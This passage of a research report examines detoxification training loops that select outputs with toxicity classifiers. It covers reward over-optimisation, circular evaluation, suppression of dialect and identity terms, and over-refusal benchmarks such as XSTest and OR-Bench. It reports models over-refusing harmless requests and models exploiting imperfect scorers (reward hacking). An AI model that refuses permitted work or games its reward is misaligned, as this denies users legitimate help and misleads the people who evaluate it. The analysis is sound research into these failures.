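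| MART, the project's own prompts | 31.4% → 4.8% | 84.7% | 17.2% → 8.0% | 53.7% |
| MART, Anthropic's prompts | 26.7% → 6.9% | 74% | 12.1% → 4.9% | 60% |
| SGEAT, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.57 → 0.43 | 25% | 0.44 → 0.36 | 18% |

In MART, Ge and colleagues added the human check because they recognised that training on a reward model's choices could teach the model to satisfy the reward model instead of people. The ratings show that the model became safer, since a fall from 17.2% to 8.0% across 752 prompts is far too large to be due to chance.

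It is less certain that overfitting explains the gap between the two measurements. On the project's own prompts, the reward model flagged almost twice as many answers as people did before training, but fewer than people did afterwards. That reversal looks like overfitting, but the reward model also flagged fewer answers than people did for ChatGPT (2.9% against 5.7%) and GPT-4 (2.7% against 5.6%). Neither of those models had trained against this reward model, so the reward model may underestimate violations by any model with careful safety training. On Anthropic's prompts, the reward model still flagged more of the trained model's answers than people did.

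The reward model and the human raters ranked all five models in the same order on both sets of prompts. A scorer can therefore rank models correctly and still exaggerate how much one has improved. Ge and colleagues report human ratings only for the starting and finished models, so the ratings can't show whether the third and fourth rounds helped.

In the SGEAT paper, Wang and colleagues had 19 models each write 25 continuations of each of 300 prompts. For every model and prompt, five people judged the continuation that Perspective had scored as most toxic. The human score is the share of judgements that were "toxic" or "very toxic", excluding "not sure" answers.

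Across the 19 models, the human and Perspective averages had a correlation of 0.97, so the points lie close to a straight line, but correlation doesn't measure how steep that line is. A line fitted to the published averages has a slope of about 0.59, so a fall of 0.10 in Perspective's score went with a fall of about 0.06 in the human score. The 1.3-billion-parameter SGEAT model fits this pattern, with a fall of 0.14 in Perspective's score and 0.08 in the human score, so there is no sign that it exploited Perspective more than the other methods did. However, all the detoxified models in the comparison relied on Perspective to select training text, so the comparison included no independent method.

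Raters saw only the continuation with the highest toxicity score, so they could find false positives but had little chance of finding abuse that Perspective missed. A veiled insult with a low score would have stayed among the 24 continuations that nobody read, and the loop could multiply errors of this kind.

The human ratings support a small advantage for SGEAT over filtered web text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the difference was 0.04 in Perspective scores and 0.02 in the human ratings. A gap of 0.02 could be noise, since two versions of the 8.3-billion-parameter model with the same Perspective score differed by 0.03 in the human ratings. But people rated the SGEAT model as less toxic at all five model sizes, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

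Lu and colleagues asked people to compare text from Quark with text from GPT-2. Raters found Quark's text less toxic in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, with no preference in the other 72%. They also preferred Quark's text for fluency, by 26% to 19%, and for relevance to the prompt, by 22% to 14%. The model had therefore not lowered its toxicity score by writing nonsense.

The comparison with GPT-2 fine-tuned on filtered web text is harder to interpret. Quark's expected maximum toxicity, as scored by Perspective, was 0.196, against 0.428 for the other model. Yet raters were evenly split on the same kind of prompts, judging each model's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons. Quark's extra improvement may have existed only in the Perspective scores, or the human test may have been too weak to detect it. If every prompt carries the same risk, the web-text model's toxicity probability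 of 0.36 means that about 1.8% of its individual completions were toxic, so ordinary pairs would seldom contain an offensive text. On story prompts, raters preferred Quark by 16% to 10%. Human ratings of each model's worst completions would help to settle the question.

### When one classifier filters and grades

All three experiments used the same classifier for training and for the main results. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and argue that it hides the classifier's errors. If Perspective misses a veiled insult, the insult enters the training set. When the trained model writes something similar, Perspective misses it again and the test records a success. Circular evaluation also hides false positives, because a model gets a better score when it stops writing harmless text that Perspective rates as offensive.

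SGEAT relied especially heavily on Perspective, using it to filter the training documents, divide the test prompts into toxic and non-toxic, score the completions and choose which ones people would rate.

Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate how much circular evaluation inflates published results, but the table above gives a rough idea. In its three rows, people confirmed between 63% and 80% of the relative improvement that the classifier measured. These percentages come from only two methods, so they shouldn't be used to correct other papers' results. Some of the shortfall would also exist without circularity, since a badly calibrated classifier can exaggerate a model's improvement even if the model was never trained on outputs the classifier chose.

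The distortion is likely to be greatest when a paper compares a method that used the scoring classifier in training with one that did not. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, comments that people had labelled non-toxic did worse as training data than text selected by Perspective. But Perspective also scored the results, and people rated 19 models, but not the one trained on human-labelled comments. The human labels may really have been less useful, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that SGEAT improved on the original model.

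Comparisons between methods that all used the same classifier are more reliable, because each method benefits from the classifier's errors. They are still not fully reliable, because a method that optimises the score more strongly can benefit more.

### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring the gap between a score and human judgement at many points during optimisation would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Finally, they optimised answers against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

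The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-K, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln K − (K − 1)/K.

R is the gain over the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of K up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with K up to 60,000.

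Under the assumptions of the previous section, each further round of best-of-4 multiplies the equivalent K by four. The next table uses the formula with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to illustrate what could happen over several rounds.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent K | KL in nats | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
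| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 0.65 |

Most of the benefit comes in the first two rounds, and the fifth makes the model worse. Performance changes little near its peak, so stopping one round too early loses little, but going several rounds too far does much more harm. A fixed score cutoff offers some protection, because further rounds stop changing the model once nearly all its outputs pass.

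Gao and colleagues explain the shape with two versions of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. One version concerns random error. Suppose a score S is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among samples with a score of s, the average true quality is

E[X | S = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

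If the classifier's errors vary as much as the true quality, only half of a selected sample's apparent advantage is real. But the real part still grows as the score rises, so random error of this kind can't make the true quality fall.

The fall must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues think it is mainly that optimisation produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In their example, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. A toxicity classifier could fail in a similar way. It may learn from web comments that text without swearing or direct insults is nearly always harmless. That would be less true of text from a model that has learned to avoid these but not contempt.

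Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models and more training comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model was hardly better than chance. The size of the model being optimised had little effect on over-optimisation, though they compared only two sizes. When they used reinforcement learning, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so its effect was similar to stopping early. They caution that this finding could depend heavily on the training settings.

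The gold model is also the main weakness of the evidence. The experiments show what happens when a small reward model imperfectly copies a large one, but not what happens when the labels themselves fail to capture what people want. They also don't give values of α and β for offensive language, because the prompts were general instructions.

### What newer experiments add

Similar curves appear in methods with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of human ones. The results closely fit the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d). Training directly on accepted and rejected pairs therefore does not avoid overoptimization. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers did not remove the problem and may have made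 it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much the peak of the curve can rise with more preference data. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons judged by a gold model of 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and found the K at which best-of-K had the highest gold score.

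The highest achievable gain rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but formulas based on M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern persisted when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the preference labels.

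Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with ln M. Ten times as many comparisons would allow about 2.3 nats more, roughly the amount that two rounds of best-of-4 add. A developer who plans many rounds therefore can't rely on a somewhat larger preference dataset to keep the scorer reliable.

Aouad and colleagues selected answers without training a model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi trained their model repeatedly in the 2025 experiment described in the previous section, and gains diminished even though they retrained the reward model in every round. Both experiments used a larger reward model as the judge, so they show how over-optimisation develops but not how quickly human readers would notice it.

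### Grading with a second classifier

The easiest remedy is to grade the trained model with a classifier that was not used to select its training data. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, and high agreement between them can be a sign that they make the same ones.

Si and colleagues compared three classifiers with the majority vote of three human annotators. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that the annotators considered toxic, and recall is the share of toxic sentences that the classifier flagged.

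| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Agreement with Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.53 | 0.64 | – |
| ToxicBert | 0.43 | 0.65 | 96% |
| A classifier built for dialogue safety | 0.78 | 0.27 | 79% |

ToxicBert and Perspective agreed on 96% of texts, but the annotators judged about half of what each flagged to be harmless, and each missed more than a third of the toxic sentences. Some of this agreement is trivial because most text is harmless. Two classifiers that each flagged a random 10% of texts would agree 82% of the time. Even so, checking Perspective's scores with ToxicBert would probably miss many of Perspective's mistakes. The precision and recall figures are approximate because toxic sentences were rare in the sample and the annotators were three of the paper's authors.

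Classifiers trained on data from the same source, such as Perspective and Detoxify, can share errors. A classifier that differs from Perspective is not necessarily a good grader. The dialogue classifier in the table disagreed with Perspective more often, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the toxic sentences.

The most useful test of a second classifier is how much of the offensive text missed by the scorer it catches. Suppose people find 100 offensive completions that the scorer accepted. A second classifier that catches 80% of offensive text overall would catch about 80 of these if its errors were independent of the scorer's. If it catches only 10, it can't give much warning of overfitting, however accurate it is overall. A language model that reads the prompt as well as the completion is more likely to do well on this test than another classifier trained on web comments, but developers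 should still check it on their own samples.

Developers also have to avoid using the second classifier to select models. A developer who trains 20 models and releases the one that scores best on the second classifier has started to optimise against that classifier too. Keeping another classifier, or a set of human ratings, for a single final test avoids this problem.

### Combining several scorers

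An ensemble scores each sample with several classifiers and combines the results. Averaging reduces errors that are specific to one classifier. If m classifiers have errors of variance v, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

In the earlier example, errors varied as much as true quality, so half of a selected sample's apparent advantage was real. Averaging five classifiers raises that share to 83% if their errors are independent, but only to 54% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Five classifiers trained on the same comments may therefore be little better than one.

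A more cautious rule accepts a sample only if every classifier passes it. This blocks any insult that at least one classifier recognises, but it also rejects more harmless text, because a false positive from any one classifier is enough to reject a sample.

Aouad and colleagues cite research from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles and other cautious scoring methods reduced over-optimisation of reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of one of these papers that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. The formula suggests that this is because averaging cannot remove an error that all the scorers share. The cited work concerns reward models in general, so its results may not fully apply to toxicity classifiers, which are often trained on closely related data.

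### Retraining the scorer

As the model changes, developers can have people label its latest samples and retrain the scorer on them. This targets the cause of the decline in the over-optimisation curve, which is that the scorer was not trained on the kind of text the model now writes.

Gao and colleagues estimated the possible benefit for reinforcement learning. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model at each stage, the final gain is

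R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k. Four stages add 1.39βd and eight add 2.08βd, so each doubling adds the same amount. The α term, which Gao and colleagues associate with random error, does not improve. They derived this result by assuming that α and β stay constant and that the distances add, but did not test it. The results of Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi suggest that retraining alone isn't enough, because a model that has already learned to exploit the old scorer may not recover. Restarting from the original model with the retrained scorer is safer.

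New labels matter more than extra training on the old ones. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues measured may understate the value of new labels, because their comparisons all came from the same original model. Labels on text that the current model writes and the scorer accepts should be more valuable, because they can expose the scorer's errors that the loop is exploiting. Aouad and colleagues list this kind of adaptive data collection as a question for future work.

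The new labels for retraining the scorer have to come from people or from a judge whose errors differ from the old scorer's. If the old scorer labels the new samples, retraining only reproduces its mistakes. A retrained scorer also needs a new acceptance threshold.

### Human audits

Only human ratings directly test whether a better score means less offensive text. MART and SGEAT show that these ratings can confirm an improvement and reveal that the classifier overstated it. Quark shows that they can also raise doubts about a large advantage in the scores. None of the three experiments reports human ratings after every round, which a developer would need to find the point at which those ratings stop improving.

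Audits are affordable at this scale. Wang and colleagues paid $0.70 per batch of ten texts and had five people rate each text, so rating all 5,700 continuations cost about $2,000 before any platform fees. To limit the raters' exposure to abuse, they kept batches to an average of at most three texts that Perspective scored as toxic.

A random sample of completions gives an unbiased estimate of the offensive rate, but it is an inefficient way to find offensive texts that the classifier misses. If 0.2% of accepted completions are offensive, a rater would find about two in 1,000. It helps to add low-scoring completions of provocative prompts and texts on which two classifiers disagree strongly, and to report their results separately from those of the random sample. Raters should see the prompt with each completion, and the test should mix completions from the original, previous and newest models.

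Human raters also make mistakes. In the study by Si and colleagues, agreement among the three annotators was 0.63 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An audit that reports only the majority vote would hide those disagreements, including cases where the only annotator who objected was the only one who recognised a coded insult.

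## Suppressing harmless speech

Overfitting to a toxicity classifier makes a model produce more of the insults the classifier misses, and the classifier's false positives suppress harmless speech. Many of these false positives involve the same subjects and ways of speaking, so the fine-tuned model handles them less often or less well.

### How false positives become missing abilities

In Jigsaw's early tests, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic only because they named an identity. They also cite research in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group now uses for itself. The table gives invented examples of harmless text that a classifier may reject.

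| Kind of text | Example | What the model may stop doing well |
|---|---|---|
| Identity terms | My wife and I are both Muslim. | Mentioning the group in ordinary stories and answers |
| Dialect | She be working late on Fridays. | Continuing a text in its writer's dialect |
| Reclaimed words | We queers throw the best parties. | Writing dialogue as members of the group speak |
| Quotation | The coach called him "a useless idiot". | Reporting abuse accurately |
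| Counterspeech | Calling refugees vermin is cruel and untrue. | Arguing against abuse |

Some of these cases are hard for people to judge too. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) gave raters instructions based on Perspective's. The raters found it unclear whether quoting an insult or being rude about Nazis counts as toxic, and how to treat a reclaimed slur when nobody knows who wrote it. If labellers mark such text as toxic, a classifier trained on their labels learns to reject it.

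If a classifier wrongly rejects harmless text on one subject more often than other text, it can remove much of that subject from the accepted set. Suppose harmless text on a subject makes up 2% of a model's output, and the classifier wrongly rejects 40% of it but only 4% of everything else. Of 10,000 completions, 200 are on the subject and 120 of those pass, along with 9,408 of the other 9,800. The subject's share falls from 2% of the output to 120/9,528, or about 1.3%, of the accepted set.

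Each such round multiplies the odds of the subject appearing by (1 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.04), or 0.625. If the error rates stay the same, the subject's share falls to 0.8% after two rounds, 0.5% after three and 0.3% after four.

The rejection rates need not stay the same in later rounds. If the cutoff is fixed and the model fits the selected samples perfectly, a second round changes nothing and the subject's share stays at 1.3%. The share keeps falling if developers tighten the cutoff or select samples by rank. It can also keep falling if the model learns to avoid the subject without learning which sentences about it pass, because the classifier then still rejects 40% of the remaining sentences about it.

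### What detoxification did to dialect and identity terms

The main evidence on these losses comes from two 2021 papers. They tested data filtering and decoding methods, which change how a model chooses tokens at run time. Neither paper tested the loop, but their results are still relevant because the methods relied on the same kinds of toxicity labels and classifiers.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). One fine-tuned the model on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. PPLM, the slow decoding method from Gehman and colleagues' tests, used a classifier to steer the choice of each token. GeDi, another decoding method, combined the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller language model. The last method drew ten completions and returned the one with the lowest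 toxicity score. All four depended on labels from Civil Comments.

The researchers measured perplexity on three sets of harmless tweets: tweets in African-American English, equivalent tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and 1,000 tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the identity mentions. Perplexity on African-American English also rose disproportionately.

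Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African-American English and White-aligned English. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. At the strongest GeDi setting that Xu and colleagues plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. That is an extreme case, but the gap grew with every technique they tested this way. Some of the overall rise in perplexity probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that change could explain the gap only if it affected the two groups of tweets very unequally.

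Crowdworkers then compared completions from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found all the detoxified models less toxic. But the models' text was worse in topic, fluency and style on African-American English prompts than on White-aligned ones. Raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often on African-American English prompts as on White-aligned ones. The fine-tuned model, the closest of the four to the loop, was the only one that raters did not find less fluent than GPT-2, but it tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

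Xu and colleagues trace these failures to two biases in the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English may mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so words for those groups appear unusually often in text labelled as toxic, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. The resulting product can work properly only for people who change how they write, or it can avoid a whole subject, like Microsoft's Zo chatbot, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

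Welbl and colleagues tested stronger interventions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained versions of it from scratch on C4, a large web corpus, after removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents. They also tested PPLM and a run-time filter that drew up to four completions and stopped at the first that a separate classifier scored as very unlikely to be toxic.

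On non-toxic prompts, the strictest data filter lowered toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.17, the run-time filter lowered it to 0.05, and using both lowered it to 0.01. Human ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity. But people judged most of the completions that still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification to be harmless.

Many of these false positives mentioned identities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's completions that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The shares probably rose because the obvious insults had largely disappeared, so mistakes about identity terms made up more of what Perspective still flagged. The increase does not mean that the filtered model wrote about these groups more often. One of the researchers read 50 of these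 flagged completions and judged 32% to be harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

When the process is repeated, the next round would reject these flagged completions. The classifier removes mainly insults in early rounds, but in later rounds it may remove mainly harmless mentions of minorities while the toxicity score continues to improve.

Strict data filtering also created differences between groups that the original model did not have. Welbl and colleagues measured loss, the average of −ln p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. The original model's loss was almost identical on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised it more for female actors. Among ethnic groups, the original model had the lowest loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans, yet filtering raised it most for them. Loss also rose more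 on tweets in African-American English than on White-aligned tweets.

A final test compared completions of tweets in the two dialects. After the strictest filtering, Perspective still gave completions of African-American English prompts a higher toxicity probability, 0.22 against 0.14. Human raters found average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples per dialect. The remaining gap may therefore have existed only in Perspective's scores. A loop with one cutoff for both dialects would still reject more completions of the African-American English prompts.

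### SGEAT's milder results

Wang and colleagues tested their 1.3-billion-parameter SGEAT model on the same Wikipedia sentences. SGEAT is one round of the loop, so this test is the most direct evidence available.

| Sentences about | Perplexity, original | Perplexity after SGEAT | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 11.6 | 12.7 | 9% |
| Female actors | 11.4 | 12.4 | 9% |
| European Americans | 13.9 | 15.1 | 9% |
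| Asian Americans | 13.5 | 14.8 | 10% |
| African Americans | 14.1 | 15.4 | 9% |
| Hispanic Americans | 15.6 | 17.2 | 10% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SGEAT did not worsen gender bias, but they point to a larger rise of 1.6 points for Hispanic Americans, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for the other ethnic groups. Most of that difference disappears in relative terms, because the original model already predicted those sentences less well.

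Several things could explain why the effect was milder than in Welbl and colleagues' experiment. SGEAT kept half of its samples rather than 22%, and it briefly fine-tuned a model already trained on unfiltered text. The test was also easy, because encyclopaedia sentences about actors and other people contain little dialect, few reclaimed words and few first-person statements about identity, the kinds of text classifiers are most likely to misjudge.

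### Why perplexity can hide the harm

Even a good perplexity result for every group does not rule out over-suppression. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a run-time filter that draws samples until it accepts one. Let c(x) be the probability that the filter accepts text x, and suppose it is never below some small number ε. The filtered model then produces x with probability

p_filtered(x) = p(x) c(x) / Z,

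where p is the original model and Z is the average acceptance probability. Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, so p_filtered(x) is at least ε p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, shows that filtering raises the loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / n.

Suppose a biased filter accepts text about women only once in 100 million attempts, so that ε is 10⁻⁸. On a 500-token text about a woman, the loss per token rises by at most 18.4/500, or 0.037 nats. Perplexity on that text therefore rises by less than 4%, although the filtered model would almost never write about a woman. The increase is small because perplexity averages the one-time penalty for the document over all its tokens.

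Welbl and colleagues extend the argument to a model trained to reproduce the filtered output, which is close to what the loop does. If training worked perfectly, the new model would have the same bias and the same small rise in loss. In practice, fine-tuning fits its target only partly. In the earlier illustration of this, four rounds cut the rejected text to about a quarter of its original frequency. For a rejected text of 500 tokens, that reduction alone adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the total loss and raises perplexity by only 0.3%.

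SGEAT's perplexity rises of 9% to 10% are much larger than that, so they probably reflect other effects of training, such as the loss of rare words. We can infer little from them about how often the model still writes about each group. A large gap in perplexity between groups is good evidence of bias, but a small gap is only weak evidence that there is none.

With the same ε and only 20 tokens, the bound allows perplexity to rise by a factor of 2.5. A more direct test is to sample from the original and trained models with the same prompts and count how many completions mention the subject. About 5,200 completions from each model give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mentions from 2% to 1.3% at the 5% significance level. Counting mentions doesn't measure writing quality, so people who know the dialect or subject should also compare the completions.

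### When the accepted sample is a refusal

A toxicity cutoff also favours refusals, which can replace harmless answers in a chat model. Suppose a model answers half of all harmless questions about a sensitive subject and refuses the rest. If the classifier wrongly rejects 40% of the answers and none of the refusals, refusals make up 63% of the accepted set, and fine-tuning on that set teaches the model to refuse more often.

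*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used test for this kind of over-refusal. It has 250 harmless questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, such as how to "kill time" or where to buy a can of coke. It also has 200 harmful questions, made by slightly changing the harmless ones, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Several types of question concern discrimination or its history. The table gives the share of harmless questions that models fully refused. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation.

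| Questions | Llama 2 70B with its system prompt | Llama 2 70B without it | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real discrimination, nonsensical group ("Why should white grapes not have kids?") | 60% | 28% | 0% |
| Nonsensical discrimination, real group | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Historical events, such as the Trail of Tears | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| All 250 | 38% | 14% | 6.4% |

With its system prompt, Llama 2 partly refused another 21.6% of the questions. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the whole request. Toxicity classifiers make similar mistakes with identity terms.

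XSTest soon became too easy for newer models, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts. A lightly restricted model wrote toxic requests in ten categories, including hate and harassment, and then rewrote each as five requests that sound harmful but are not. Three other models voted on which were safe. A request they rejected could still qualify if another model's answer to it was harmless. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts and about 600 toxic ones for comparison.

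Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so safer models generally refused more harmless prompts too. Over three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals of the hardest harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. GPT-4 was much safer than that version and refused about as few harmless prompts, so greater safety doesn't always require more over-refusal.

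The hardest subset contains roughly 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused, so refusal rates on it are far higher than in ordinary use, but it is still useful for comparing models. Llama 2 70B refused 96% of these prompts, and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3%. In the hate category, the rates were 98.5% and 5.6%. Cui and colleagues note that the newer Llama models also answer more toxic prompts, which accounts for some of the improvement.

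### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 on the harmless prompts from XSTest, the newer FalseReject, and the hard part of OR-Bench. It counted an answer as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard prompts | FalseReject |
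|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

These models now rarely fail XSTest, but they still refuse many harmless prompts that researchers designed to be difficult. The refusal rates for Opus 5 also exclude requests that a separate classifier stops before the model finishes answering, and retraining the model would not change those blocks. The classifier blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, so users would have received no answer to almost a quarter of them.

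Companies' own tests produce much lower figures. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Opus 4. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports 0.23% for Opus 4.5, mainly for requests about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Most of the difference between these rates and Jordan's probably comes from the prompts, since the public benchmarks deliberately collect requests that models get wrong.

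A low average refusal rate can also hide a very high rate on one subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology requests and Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Each rate comes from only 12 prompts, repeated five times, so neither is precise, but both are far above the usual averages. A developer that measures only the overall rate could miss the same problem with religion, sexuality or race.

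### Testing the remedies

MART and Reflection AI also require a high helpfulness score, so a refusal can't pass just by being polite. But this second score can't restore a harmless sample that the toxicity classifier has rejected, such as a sentence about being gay. The requirement therefore reduces over-refusal but does little to protect harmless text that contains identity terms, dialect or quotations.

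Adding harmless prompts to the training data has better experimental support, because it may explain why wrong refusals fell in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Developers can use Cui and colleagues' rewriting method to produce many harmless prompts that resemble offensive ones. They should read a sample, because the three models that vote on whether a prompt is harmless wrongly passed 16% of the prompts that experts had labelled toxic. They also need to keep the test prompts out of the training data, or the model may learn to answer those prompts without becoming less cautious with others.

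These prompts help only if the scorer accepts good answers to them. If the prompts are openings of tweets in African-American English and the scorer rejects most completions in that dialect, the accepted completions will mostly switch to standard English or change the subject. The extra prompts will then train the model to do the same.

Telling a model to be safe and helpful can still make it refuse more harmless prompts. When Cui and colleagues added such an instruction to the system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts but 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large did better, refusing about 20% more of the toxic prompts and about 10% more of the harmless ones. Developers who use a safety instruction during sampling and remove it before fine-tuning may therefore train the extra refusals into the model, unless a judge filters them out.

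Checking errors separately for each group addresses false positives more directly. In the example at the start of this section, the classifier rejects 80 harmless completions on the subject out of 10,000. People could read those 80 in about an hour and return them to the training set, which would bring the subject's share back to 2%.

Giving each of the 120 accepted completions a weight of 1.6 would have almost the same effect on the share, and nobody would have to read any completions. But it wouldn't restore the kinds of sentence that the classifier rejects. If most of the 80 were first-person statements, the model would write about the group as often as before, but seldom in the voice of its members. Human review is better for small groups. Weighting is only a partial remedy, but it takes less work when the group is large.

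Less biased labels would correct the problem at its source, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Xu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions or categories that labellers use, and warn that this may cost more. They also say that existing methods for training fair classifiers on biased data are far from perfect. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that classifiers take into account who is speaking, who is the target and what came before, which would help separate counterspeech and reclaimed words from abuse. They also want scores to reflect how much people disagree, and developers to document who labelled the data. No one has yet tested any of these proposals by running the loop with the old and new labels and comparing what the models can still write.

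### How much loss is acceptable

Some loss of harmless speech may be worth accepting. Welbl and colleagues argue that members of a group can use a reclaimed slur safely, but that a language model has no identity and so should not generate the slur. They acknowledge that this would be the wrong policy for some applications.

The argument is convincing for products that speak to strangers in their own voice, such as a customer-service assistant or a homework helper for children. These products can do without reclaimed slurs, most swearing and most crude jokes. The argument is much weaker for fiction and translation, where the words belong to a character or another author. Content moderators, historians and journalists need models that can quote and explain abuse. No product becomes less offensive by avoiding ordinary mentions of gay people or by giving worse answers to people who write in African-American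 English.

How much caution is reasonable also depends on the stakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. That trade-off can be sensible when a harmful answer could help someone attack a computer network. Missing a mild insult does far less damage, so preventing it justifies fewer wrong rejections.

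If only some products need strict limits, a run-time filter is usually a better choice than more rounds of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model for every use. Developers can apply a filter to a children's product and leave it out of a translation tool.
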